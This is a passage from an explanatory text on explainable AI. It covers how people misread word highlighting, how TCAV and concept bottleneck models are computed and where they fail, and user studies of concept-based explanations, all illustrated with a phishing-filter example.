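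The researchers had in fact chosen the shades at random, separately for each participant. The same word therefore appeared in many shades, so the researchers could separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the ratings from the colour and other properties, allowing for some people giving higher ratings in general. If people had responded to the colour alone, the other properties would have had no effect.

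The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again with random colours. In a third experiment, 60 people saw English reviews coloured using integrated gradients. Colour strongly affected the ratings each time, but other properties also had significant effects, as the table shows.

| Property | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
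|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How far into the experiment the sentence came | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emotional tone of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Frequency of the word in ordinary text | No | No | Yes |
| Position, capital letters, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

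Only word length affected the ratings in all three experiments. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. A word's position in its sentence affected only the German ratings, so the evidence for that effect is much weaker.

In the German results, one step on the seven-point scale corresponds to about 1.7 units in the statistical model. An initial capital letter added 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a step. Words that say when something happens, such as "today", scored 1.70 units higher than punctuation marks of the same colour, or about one full step, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 steps either way. If readers of emails respond similarly, the clerk will see "today" as more important than an equally dark comma, even if both contributed the same amount.

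Readers also seem to have rated words partly by how much those words would have mattered to them. In the first experiment, participants gave strongly positive and negative words higher ratings than fairly neutral words of the same colour. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, commenting that it had no obvious reason to be important. This makes it harder to use highlighting to expose a model's reliance on irrelevant features, because a reader may dismiss a coloured comma as absurd.

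Schuff and colleagues tried two ways of correcting these misperceptions. In the first, a program adjusted the colours. It used the results of the first experiment to predict how important each word would seem, compared this with how important the same colour would make it seem in a neutral context, and made the word lighter or darker to reduce the difference. The program went through each sentence repeatedly, because changing one word's colour changes the ranks of the others. The second method replaced the colours with a bar for each word, with the same width and maximum height whatever the word's length.

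With adjusted colours, ratings no longer drifted over the course of the experiment, but word length still distorted them in a different way. The bars removed the effect of word length but not the drift. Neither method removed most of the other distortions, and people shown the bars still judged words relative to the rest of the sentence. Adjusting the colours also makes the explanation less faithful, because the shades no longer match the calculated contributions. A reader who perceives colours differently from the average participant could be worse off.

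### The influence of neighbouring words

The colours around a word could affect how readers judge its colour, even if they would judge it perfectly in isolation. "York" means something different after "New", so a reader may not treat the two as separate pieces of evidence. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 sentences from Wikipedia and another supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on Shapley values. Both experiments again found effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and time spent on the task.

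The researchers compared neighbours that formed a phrase with the rated word, as in "ice hockey", to neighbours that did not. With random colours, a word of medium shade seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and belonged to the same phrase, an effect psychologists call assimilation. A darker, unrelated neighbour made the word seem less important, which is called contrast. In our email, a dark "reply" might make "now" seem more important because they form a phrase, while a dark "today" might make "reply" seem less important.

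These effects were small compared with the effect of the colour itself, and some were only just significant. They also changed when the colours came from Shapley values. In that experiment, the influence came from the neighbour on the right within a phrase, which produced assimilation for pale words and contrast for words of medium shade. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the Shapley values of neighbouring words depend on each other. They present their results as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. Designers could not yet use these results to correct a display, but colouring whole phrases might avoid some of the problem.

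### The reasons readers supply

A highlight doesn't show why a word matters, so readers may supply their own reasons. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) cite Schuff and colleagues as finding that people made up incorrect reasons for randomly highlighted words. Schuff and colleagues emphasise a somewhat weaker claim, that participants mixed their own view of a word's importance with the colour. But some of the comments they quote do contain invented accounts of the model. One participant gave a surname the lowest rating and explained that the model had probably not noticed it, although the colours were random and no model had produced them.

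Readers are especially tempted to invent a reason when a highlighted word seems to support the opposite prediction. Qu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that "problems" was a sign of a positive review, because satisfied customers write phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" was a sign of a negative one, because reviewers usually mention fit only when a product doesn't fit. "Minutes" was a positive sign for car accessories, where reviewers used it to praise a quick installation, but a negative sign for pet supplies, where they used it to complain that something had broken within minutes. These patterns also held for reviews outside the training data, so a reader who dismissed them as mistakes would be wrong.

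The researchers asked 300 people to judge such words. Each person saw four words, one at a time, and decided whether each was a sign of a positive or negative review, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence. The participants were divided into six groups of 50, with different information to help them:

- The first group had no help.
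- The second saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word.
- The third saw common phrases containing the word, sorted into positive and negative, with a few example reviews.
- The fourth saw a pie chart of how often the word appeared in positive and negative reviews.
- The last two saw the pie chart together with either the reviews or the phrases.

People without help chose the right direction half the time, no better than guessing. The pie chart improved people's choices but not their ability to describe valid situations, and they did not find it significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than no help. The phrases improved both the choices and the descriptions. The full reviews took longer to read and, on their own, did not significantly improve the choice of direction. The groups with two kinds of information did best overall, although they were no more confident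 in their answers.

Answers to the last question could not show whether people understood the classifier or were just willing to accept any word, because all the words were strong evidence for the classifier and "yes" was always correct. A display that only made people more willing to accept words would have scored well. Qu and colleagues see this danger in the pie chart, which they say could persuade people that a model is right without showing them why.

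For the filter that learned about "today", a display like the third group's would list phrases such as "closes today" from phishing emails and "see you today" from honest ones. The clerk could then see that the evidence concerned a particular word. Listing phrases for every word would be impractical, but a program could select the puzzling ones. Qu and colleagues had a language model called BART estimate whether each of 600 words sounded positive or negative, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with people's answers. A system could therefore compare such estimates with the classifier's weights and add phrases only where the two conflict.

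### Confidence in what the display leaves out

An explanation that seems easy to understand may make wrong inferences more likely. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease from seven measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation.

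One of the explanations was feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall. Participants correctly judged 68% of the statements about what the chart showed. The other statement was, for example, that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The chart could not support this because it showed how much each measurement mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

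Participants were much worse at recognising such gaps. They did best, at 39%, with an explanation of the form "had your glucose been 150 and your body mass index 30, the model would have predicted a low risk". Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. They scored significantly lower with the feature importance chart, although they found it easier to understand. With the chart, those who wrongly claimed to know the answer were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer".

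Some of these errors may come from the test, since people may feel that choosing "cannot infer" admits failure. On average, they chose it for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. But people had the same options for every explanation, so any such reluctance cannot easily account for the differences between explanations.

The bar chart described the whole model, while highlighting usually explains a single prediction, so the percentages do not carry over directly. However, highlighting can also fail to show the direction of a word's effect. If a display coloured words red according to the size of their contribution, whether they pushed towards phishing or away from it, a greeting that lowered the phishing score could appear in the same dark red as a deadline that raised it. Using two colours would fix this, but the clerk would still not know why the greeting mattered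 or whether it would have the same effect in another email.

### Highlights and decisions

Readers who misjudge highlights may still make better decisions with them. Lai and Tan asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They used 800 real TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 that paid workers had invented. The model judged 87% of the test reviews correctly, while people working alone got about half right. Each version of the display had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for correct answers.

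Some participants saw highlighted words but not the model's label. The highlights did not show whether a word suggested a genuine or a fake review, as this would have revealed the label. They improved accuracy only slightly. This makes sense because a word such as "Chicago" can be a strong sign of a fake review without looking suspicious. Showing the label raised accuracy from 51% without help to roughly 62%, a relative improvement of about 21%. Adding a statement that the model was about 87% accurate raised it to the 74.6% cited earlier, a 46% improvement over no help. Showing the label with explanations instead of this statement had about the same effect.

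At first sight, this is a success for highlighting. But the model was so much better than the participants that almost anything that made them follow it more often would have improved their results. Suppose someone follows the label in a random share *s* of cases and answers alone in the rest:

expected accuracy = s × model's accuracy + (1 − s) × person's accuracy

The table shows the results of this formula for Lai and Tan's task and for an invented task in which the person and the model are equally good.

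| Share of labels followed at random | Person 51%, model 87% | Person 80%, model 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 80% |
| 30% | 62% | 80% |
| 65% | 74% | 80% |
| 100% | 87% | 80% |

Following a random 30% of the labels gives about the same accuracy as participants achieved with the label alone, and following 65% comes close to their accuracy when they also saw the statement of accuracy. We therefore can't conclude from accuracy in this experiment that explanations helped people recognise good advice. Lai and Tan found that participants trusted correct labels somewhat more often than wrong ones, so they weren't following the model entirely blindly, but they would have been most accurate if they had accepted every label.

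Other evidence suggests that part of the effect depended little on which words were highlighted. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that in Lai and Tan's study, highlighting words increased people's trust in the model's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. Participants also trusted predictions more when the display stated the model's accuracy, even if it was poor. They seem to have taken the extra information partly as a sign that the predictions could be trusted.

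Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, including judging whether reviews were positive or negative, so that people would gain no advantage by blindly agreeing with it. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations such as highlighted words did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

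The last column of the table shows that extra agreement of this kind does not improve results on average when the person and the AI are equally good. It can make results worse if the person was already overruling the AI at the right moments. If highlighting led the ideal clerk in the earlier example to accept every label, the score would fall from ten out of ten to eight.

In both experiments, explanations made people agree with the AI more often. Whether this looked like an improvement depended on the difference in accuracy between the AI and the people, so the two results are consistent. Lai and Tan's design suits an organisation that has a model much more accurate than people and wants them to use it, but it is less suitable for finding out whether highlighting helps a clerk catch the filter's mistakes.

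Uncertainty highlighting also increased agreement with a language model in the 2026 experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues described earlier, although the colours were meant as a warning. This result supports the general concern about coloured text, but it does not show how people would respond to relevance highlighting from a current model.

### When highlighting helps

Highlighting is more useful when the highlighted passage is enough to answer the question. Suppose a long email from "your bank" asks the clerk, near the end, to reply with a password. If the filter highlights that sentence, the clerk can reject the email without reading the rest. The clerk does not need to know how the filter works, because the request is good evidence of fraud by itself. Highlighting "today" helps the clerk find the word faster but not decide whether the email is fraudulent, because honest senders also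 set deadlines.

Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Feng and Boyd-Graber that supports this use of highlighting. Experts and novices played a trivia game with help from an AI and three types of explanation. Highlighting the words that matched between the question and the proposed answer helped players decide more quickly whether to trust the AI. Experts and novices trusted and used the explanations differently. One plausible reason is that experts can recognise which matching words identify the answer, while novices see only that some words match. Highlighting could then save experts time but falsely reassure novices, so faster decisions are an advantage only if they remain accurate.

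Highlighting can also help people improve a model. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite work by Kulesza and others in which participants made an email classifier more accurate after seeing how important individual words were to it. In a later version, the program also highlighted the words in the emails. An odd highlight is useful here because the reader can act on it. For example, a clerk who sees a highlighted comma could set the classifier to ignore commas, which would improve its later predictions as well as the decision about that email.

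## How concept-based explanations are computed

Highlighting "today" doesn't show whether the filter recognises urgency or has only learned that one word. Concept-based methods test this by examining the network's internal representation, where emails with different wording can lie close together. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the most influential of these methods, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV works on an existing network without retraining, and users can test any concept for which they can collect examples.

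### From examples to a direction

To test the filter for the concept of time pressure, an engineer collects a set of emails with a deadline and a set of random emails. The engineer runs both sets through the filter and records the filter's internal representation of each email at one layer. A program then trains a linear separator, a flat boundary that separates the deadline emails from the random ones as well as possible. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the arrow at right angles to this boundary that points towards the deadline emails. A few examples are sometimes enough, and Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept to show that a network associated dumbbells with arms.

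A simpler way to find such an arrow is to subtract the average representation of the random emails from that of the deadline emails. Suppose a layer of a small network represents each email with two numbers. The deadline emails average (1.8, 1.6) and the random emails average (0.6, 0.0), so the subtraction gives (1.2, 1.6). This arrow has a length of 2, and dividing by the length gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8).

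*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) draws the arrow from the average of all the examples to the average of the concept examples. When both sets have the same number of emails, the overall average is (1.2, 0.8), and the arrow from there to (1.8, 1.6) is again (0.6, 0.8). *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two calculations always give the same direction. It also shows that ridge regression, a common way to train a linear separator, gives nearly the same direction if the sets are equally large and training strongly penalises large weights.

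Averaging is much faster than training a separator. FastCAV was on average 46 times as fast as the support vector machine, the original software's default separator. Speed matters because some recent image models produce more than a million numbers per picture at a single layer, and one test can require hundreds of CAVs. The two methods give identical directions only under strong assumptions, such as that the examples vary equally in every direction, but Schmalwasser and colleagues found that both methods led to similar conclusions in practice.

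If the boundary also separates new emails well, the layer contains information about deadlines, but the filter may not use it. For example, a layer might distinguish French emails from English ones almost perfectly even if the language has no effect on the filter's predictions.

### The TCAV score

To find out whether a concept affects the label, the method calculates how the class score would change if the internal representation moved slightly along the CAV. This is the concept sensitivity:

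S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · CAV

Here f(x) is the representation of email x at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, which turns the representation into a logit for phishing. The gradient ∇h shows how fast the logit changes with each number in the representation. The dot product multiplies the gradient and the CAV number by number and adds up the results to give S(x), which is called a directional derivative. If S(x) is 0.2, a step of length 0.1 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.02.

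The table shows the calculation for four phishing emails with the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Email | Gradient | Calculation | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) | 0.2 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | (−1.0, 0.5) | 0.6 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × 0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.2 |

The TCAV score is the share of inputs in a class with a positive sensitivity:

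TCAV score = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

A score near 1 means moving towards the concept raises the class score for almost all inputs. A score near 0 usually means it lowers the class score, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. It would still be 0.75 if email B had a sensitivity of 0.001 instead of 0.7, or if email C had a sensitivity of −20, although a step towards time pressure would then lower C's logit far more than it raised the other three logits combined. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the sensitivities. This average is 0.225 for the emails in the table and would be −4.7 if C's sensitivity were −20.

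Any two sets of emails, even random ones, produce a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the separator repeatedly, typically 500 times, with new random examples each time. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. In one network, this test filtered out a misleading result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

With 500 runs, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference from 0.5 is more than four times its standard error. The test also doesn't check the concept examples, because these stay the same in every run. If the engineer had mistakenly used 30 random emails as the examples of time pressure, the quirks of those emails would affect all 500 CAVs, and the score could differ consistently from 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations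 for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a comparison that guards against this, in which a concept must score significantly differently from sets of random examples treated as concepts.

Kim and colleagues also checked the method in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that still recognised the objects when the captions were missing must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for the picture and caption concepts closely matched the results of this check. This is good evidence that the method can work, though captions and objects are easier to tell apart than time pressure and threat of loss.

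### One email and a whole class

Suppose email C in the table is our email, "Account closes today, reply now", and its representation is (2, 1). Its projection on the CAV is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

This is the concept activation, which measures how strongly time pressure registers in this email. It is not a probability, so we need something to compare it with. The averages used to find the CAV have activations of 2.36 for deadline emails and 0.36 for random ones. Our email is above the halfway point of 1.36, so a display could list "time pressure".

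We now have three numbers for the same concept:

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Concept activation | 2.0 | Time pressure registers strongly in this email |
| Concept sensitivity | −0.2 | Slightly more time pressure would lower this email's phishing score |
| TCAV score | 0.75 | Slightly more time pressure would raise the score of three in four phishing emails |

A clerk who saw "Time pressure: 0.75" beside the email might wrongly think that the filter was 75% sure the email contained a deadline, or that the deadline accounted for three quarters of the phishing score. But the number would be the same beside every email labelled phishing, including those without a deadline, so it cannot help the clerk tell a correct label from a wrong one. A class could have a TCAV score of 1 even if none of its emails contained a deadline, because the score describes what would happen if they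 moved towards one. The clerk might also conclude that time pressure raised this email's phishing score, when a little more of it would have lowered that score.

The sensitivity of −0.2 is specific to this email, but it doesn't show how much the deadline contributed to the label. Like gradient times input, it can miss the effect of something that is already fully present. If the phishing score rose with time pressure up to an activation of 1.5 and then stayed level, this email, at 2.0, would have a sensitivity of zero, even if removing the deadline would change the label. The TCAV score would treat the email like one with a negative sensitivity, because zero is not positive.

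*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) mentions two methods that adapt TCAV to single inputs. CAVLI combines TCAV with LIME, and Visual-TCAV combines it with a heatmap based on integrated gradients. These methods are closer to what the clerk needs, but they also require the choices that come with those attribution methods, such as a baseline.

Class-level scores are more useful to someone who can change the model. Kim and colleagues analysed a network that graded eye damage from diabetes on a scale from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network did often misclassify grade 1 cases as grade 2. A doctor who saw this wanted the model to give the aneurysms less weight. For an individual patient, she would still have to check whether they were present.

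Concept activations are often noisy. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) calculated them for each token, which in a picture is a small patch. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the patches showing the dog scored highly for "person" as well as "animal". Many tokens that did belong to a concept scored no higher for it than unrelated tokens did.

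Goldberg and colleagues detected concepts more reliably by using only tokens that scored above a high cutoff. Averaging over all the tokens could hide a concept that occupies only a few words, such as a deadline in a long email. With an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, their method had an F1 score of 0.45 on a set of texts labelled with emotions, compared with 0.28 for averaging and 0.35 for the best alternative they tried. It scored 0.64 and 0.70 on two other sets of texts. A clerk using a detector with an F1 score of 0.45 would still see many wrong concepts or miss many real ones.

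### The choice of examples

A CAV depends on the examples used to find it. Suppose the engineer keeps the same deadline emails, which average (1.8, 1.6), but compares them with advertising newsletters instead of random emails. If the newsletters average (2.6, 1.0), the CAV becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The four phishing emails now have sensitivities of −1.1, −0.1, 1.1 and −0.1, and the TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Time pressure now seems to make most of the phishing emails look less like phishing to the filter, even though neither the filter nor those emails have changed.

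Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found large effects of this kind with real data. They explained a network that sorted photographs into 365 types of scene, using two collections of photographs with objects labelled by people. For 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each collection and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was below 0.09. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so this low average means that the two CAVs for a concept had very little in common. Yet each CAV usually detected its concept well in the collection it was trained on.

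Other concept-based methods had the same problem. One method explained each type of scene with a weighted list of objects. For a hockey arena, the most important objects were grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with one collection, but playthings and roads with the other. Another method named individual units of the network, and 60 of the 123 units compared received very different names with the two collections. One unit was labelled a pool table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other.

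Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused this. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of the photographs in one collection and 0.5% in the other. The researchers recommend using examples similar to the model's training data. For the mail filter, this would mean taking both sets of examples from the kind of mail the office receives. Even then, if all the deadline examples came from phishing emails, the CAV might represent fraud in general.

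Looking at the inputs with the highest activations can expose such mistakes. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV had picked up the executives' clothes. An engineer could sort new emails by time pressure in the same way and read the top-ranked ones.

### Unstable scores

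Even with the right kind of examples, a CAV depends partly on which ones the engineer happens to draw. Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed and varied the random ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Using four times as many therefore roughly halves the typical error. They found the same pattern in experiments with images, tables, text and combinations of images and text.

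A stable CAV does not guarantee a stable TCAV score. Suppose time pressure has no effect on the prediction for email D, so its true sensitivity is zero. Small errors in the CAV will make the estimate slightly positive in about half of the runs and slightly negative in the rest. The TCAV score of the four emails will keep jumping between 0.75 and 0.50, however many random examples the engineer uses. Averaging over several runs reduces the jumps, but if examples are limited, more runs mean fewer examples for each CAV, which makes each one less accurate.

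*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count of positive signs with a smoother calculation. The method trains one CAV on all the examples and estimates how much each email's sensitivity varies by chance, expressed as a standard deviation. It divides the sensitivity by this standard deviation and uses the cumulative normal distribution to turn the result into a number between 0 and 1. Under the paper's assumptions, this number is the probability that the email's true sensitivity is positive. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for all four emails in the table, A and D count as 0.84 each, B as almost 1 and C as 0.16. The class score is the average of these four numbers, 0.71.

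This only reduces the problem. An email with a true sensitivity of zero still gets a random score between 0 and 1, but with a third of the variance of a coin flip between the two. The new score still doesn't measure the size of an effect, because a tiny sensitivity counts as almost 1 if the estimate is precise enough. Smoothing also can't correct for a badly chosen set of examples.

### Correlated concepts and manipulation

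Fraudsters who set a deadline usually also threaten some loss, so the two concepts may have similar CAVs. If the CAV for "threat of loss" is (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity with the CAV for time pressure is 0.96. A change along the time pressure CAV that raises the activation of time pressure by 1 will also raise the activation of threat of loss by 0.96. A display could therefore list both concepts for an email with a deadline and no threat, and the clerk might take them for two separate pieces of evidence.

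Kim and colleagues consider some overlap between related concepts natural and propose relative CAVs to handle it. The engineer trains the separator to distinguish emails with a deadline from emails with a threat, instead of distinguishing each set from random emails. The resulting direction shows which of the two concepts an email resembles more, but not whether either is present. Collecting deadline emails without threats would also help separate the concepts.

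Wenkmann and Garreau describe research by Nicolson and colleagues that found two problems besides overlap. The same concept can have different directions at different layers, and in images its direction can depend on where the concept appears. A developer who tests many layers and reports only the one with the clearest result could therefore mislead readers, even unintentionally.

Someone could also mislead people on purpose. *Concept Activation Vectors*, by Schnoor and colleagues, reports that CAVs can depend strongly on the comparison examples, which developers choose more or less arbitrarily. The paper demonstrates an attack on a small image network that manipulates the CAV to raise or lower the sensitivities of selected classes. It presents the attack as a worst case and leaves a general study of robustness to future work. In the newsletter example, a company that wanted to hide its filter's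 reliance on deadlines could simply try several comparison sets and publish only the most flattering score. An auditor would need to see both sets of examples and repeat the calculation with others.

### Concept bottleneck models

Some methods search for concepts in a network that was not explicitly trained to learn them. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead predicts a value between 0 and 1 for each named concept, then calculates the label from these values alone. Developers usually need training examples that people have annotated with both the label and every concept.

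Suppose the second stage of such a filter uses this formula:

z = −2.0 + 2.0 × time pressure + 1.5 × threat of loss + 1.2 × request for a reply − 3.0 × known sender

For our email, the first stage gives 0.9 for time pressure, 0.8 for threat of loss, 1.0 for a request for a reply and 0 for a known sender. The logit is

z = −2.0 + 1.8 + 1.2 + 1.2 − 0 = 2.2

and the clerk sees "Phishing, 90%". The display can show exactly how much each concept contributed, because the second stage is a simple sum.

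The clerk can also correct a concept. If the clerk recognises the sender as the office's web host and changes "known sender" from 0 to 1, the logit falls to −0.8 and the display changes to "Legitimate, 69%". Relevance highlighting only let the clerk accept or reject the label, whereas correcting a concept adds a fact that the model combines with the other concepts.

Correcting a concept helps only if the person is right about it. A clerk deceived by a forged address would make the same change and turn a correct label into a wrong one. The clerk also can't add a fact that none of the listed concepts covers. If the web host's emails are legitimate only for trial accounts, and there is no concept for trial accounts, the clerk has to overrule the filter's label directly.

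The concept values passed from the first stage to the second can carry information about things other than the named concepts, a problem called leakage. Suppose the first stage gives 0.92 for time pressure when an email comes from a free webmail address and 0.98 when it comes from a company, although the deadlines are equally urgent. A second stage more complex than our formula could learn to treat values below 0.95 as a sign of fraud. The clerk would see "time pressure" for both emails, but they would get different labels because of the senders' addresses, which the display doesn't mention.

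Leakage also makes corrections unpredictable. If the clerk changed 0.92 to 1 to confirm that there was a deadline, the filter might label the email legitimate, because the change would have erased the hidden sign of a webmail address. Developers can reduce leakage by rounding every value to 0 or 1 before the second stage. This removes the hidden differences, but it also removes real uncertainty, such as when the first stage rates a concept at 0.55. If accuracy falls sharply after rounding, the second stage probably relied on more than the presence or absence of the named concepts.

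The first stage can be as hard to interpret as any other neural network. If all the training emails with a deadline contained the word "today", the network might learn to detect only that word and output this as "time pressure". The display would then mislead the clerk in the same way as the highlighted word. A developer therefore has to test each concept on new emails with different wording.

The design also makes sense only if the model can recognise the concepts reliably. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to learn than the answers they are meant to explain. They trained simple classifiers for concepts on the features of an existing image network and scored them with average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. For bird species, a standard test for concept bottleneck models, the median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.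 For scenes, it was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, but the five concepts most important in explaining them scored lower, from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors.

These results make it doubtful that the scene network first recognises a toilet and then infers a bathroom, but they don't rule it out, because several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Weak signals are a more serious problem for the reader than for the classifier, because a display that lists individual concepts needs each of them to be right. Schnoor and colleagues also report in *Concept Activation Vectors* that concept bottleneck models are easier to interpret but typically lose some accuracy as a result.

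### Missing concepts

A list of concepts can also be accurate and still leave out something the model needs. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which compares the accuracy achievable from the concepts alone with the accuracy of the full model:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of model − accuracy of guessing)

If the filter is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the best classifier that sees only the concept scores is right 70% of the time, the completeness is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5.

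One missing concept can make all the others useless. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that checks whether the number of active features is odd or even, where each feature is independently active half the time. Completeness is 1 with all the features but drops to 0 if any one is missing, because the rest then predict the model's output no better than guessing. Real classifiers are rarely so extreme, but a list of plausible concepts may well omit the one that decides a difficult case.

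A completeness of 1 doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts. If phishing emails always contain both a deadline and a strange sender, a separate classifier could predict the labels from deadlines alone, even if the model relies on the sender.

### Concepts discovered in text

When the important concepts are unknown, a program can search for them. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that group similar internal representations or break them down into recurring components. These groups have no names, and people often cannot tell what their members have in common. Other systems use a large language model to propose the concepts and decide which ones a text contains, but that decision is as hard to inspect as any other language model output.

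Their own system, ECO-Concept, learns to classify texts and discovers concepts at the same time. In their experiments, it used 20 concepts for each task. Each begins as a random list of numbers, called a prototype, and training adjusts the prototypes as follows:

1. A language model called RoBERTa turns each token of a text into an internal representation.
2. The concepts compete for each token, and those with the most similar prototypes get most of its attention.
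3. For each concept, the program adds up the attention over all the tokens. The total is the concept activation.
4. A linear formula calculates the class scores from the 20 activations.

Training rewards the program for predicting the correct labels and for learning distinct concepts that each respond to similar passages in different texts. For example, the program might learn a concept that responds to "today", "midnight" and "within the hour", even though no one has labelled any deadlines.

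To make the concepts easier to understand, the researchers add a test with two OpenAI language models. GPT-4o receives ten texts in which the concept is highly active, with the relevant words marked, and writes a description of the concept. The smaller GPT-4o mini then uses this description to mark the words that should belong to the concept in 100 other texts. If its marks differ from the concept's actual attention, the program adjusts the concept to reduce the difference. It also suppresses concepts that GPT-4o labels as meaningless. In the experiments, the descriptions stopped changing within three rounds.

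Sun and colleagues tested ECO-Concept on seven sets of texts, including film reviews, news articles and tweets. It classified them about as well as ordinary language models that give no explanations, and better than other systems that discover concepts without labels. It therefore seems to avoid much of the accuracy loss that usually comes with concept-based explanations.

The comprehensibility test uses language models instead of people and checks the description only against the words that receive attention. RoBERTa mixes information from the whole text into each token's representation before the concepts compete for that token. The attention on "today" could therefore be slightly higher in emails from strangers, which would change the class score, but the description would still be "deadlines". This would be the same kind of leakage as in a concept bottleneck model, and a good match between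 the description and the marked words would not reveal it.

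## How people decide with concept-based explanations

People can find a list of concepts easy to understand and still make no better decisions with it. The first evidence that concept bottleneck models could help came from a simulation by Koh and colleagues, in which the models' labels became more accurate when a program replaced wrongly detected concepts with the true ones. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* that no person made these corrections. The simulation therefore could not show whether people would notice wrong concepts, correct them properly or decide better afterwards.

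*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 705 people. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The model was wrong about two of the ten, one from each class. The researchers warned participants that the AI could make mistakes and promised £5 to the five most accurate people in each condition.

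The study had four conditions. Some participants worked without the AI, and others saw only the label it predicted. A third group saw the label and six concepts, each in a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. The fourth group saw the same information and could click a box to switch its concept on or off, which updated the label.

| What participants saw | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
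|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, neither version of the concept display was significantly more accurate overall than the label alone.

### Phishing emails

In the email task, "problem alert", "time pressure" and "attachment interaction" counted towards fraud, while "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request" counted towards a legitimate email. Bogani and colleagues chose "reply request" as a sign of a legitimate email because it was among the most common features of the legitimate emails in their collection, although the invented filter in the previous section treated it as a sign of phishing.

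The researchers removed senders' addresses and replaced names with placeholders so that participants could not judge the emails by clues the model ignored. This made the study a better test of the concepts but less realistic, because a clerk at work might recognise the web host's address.

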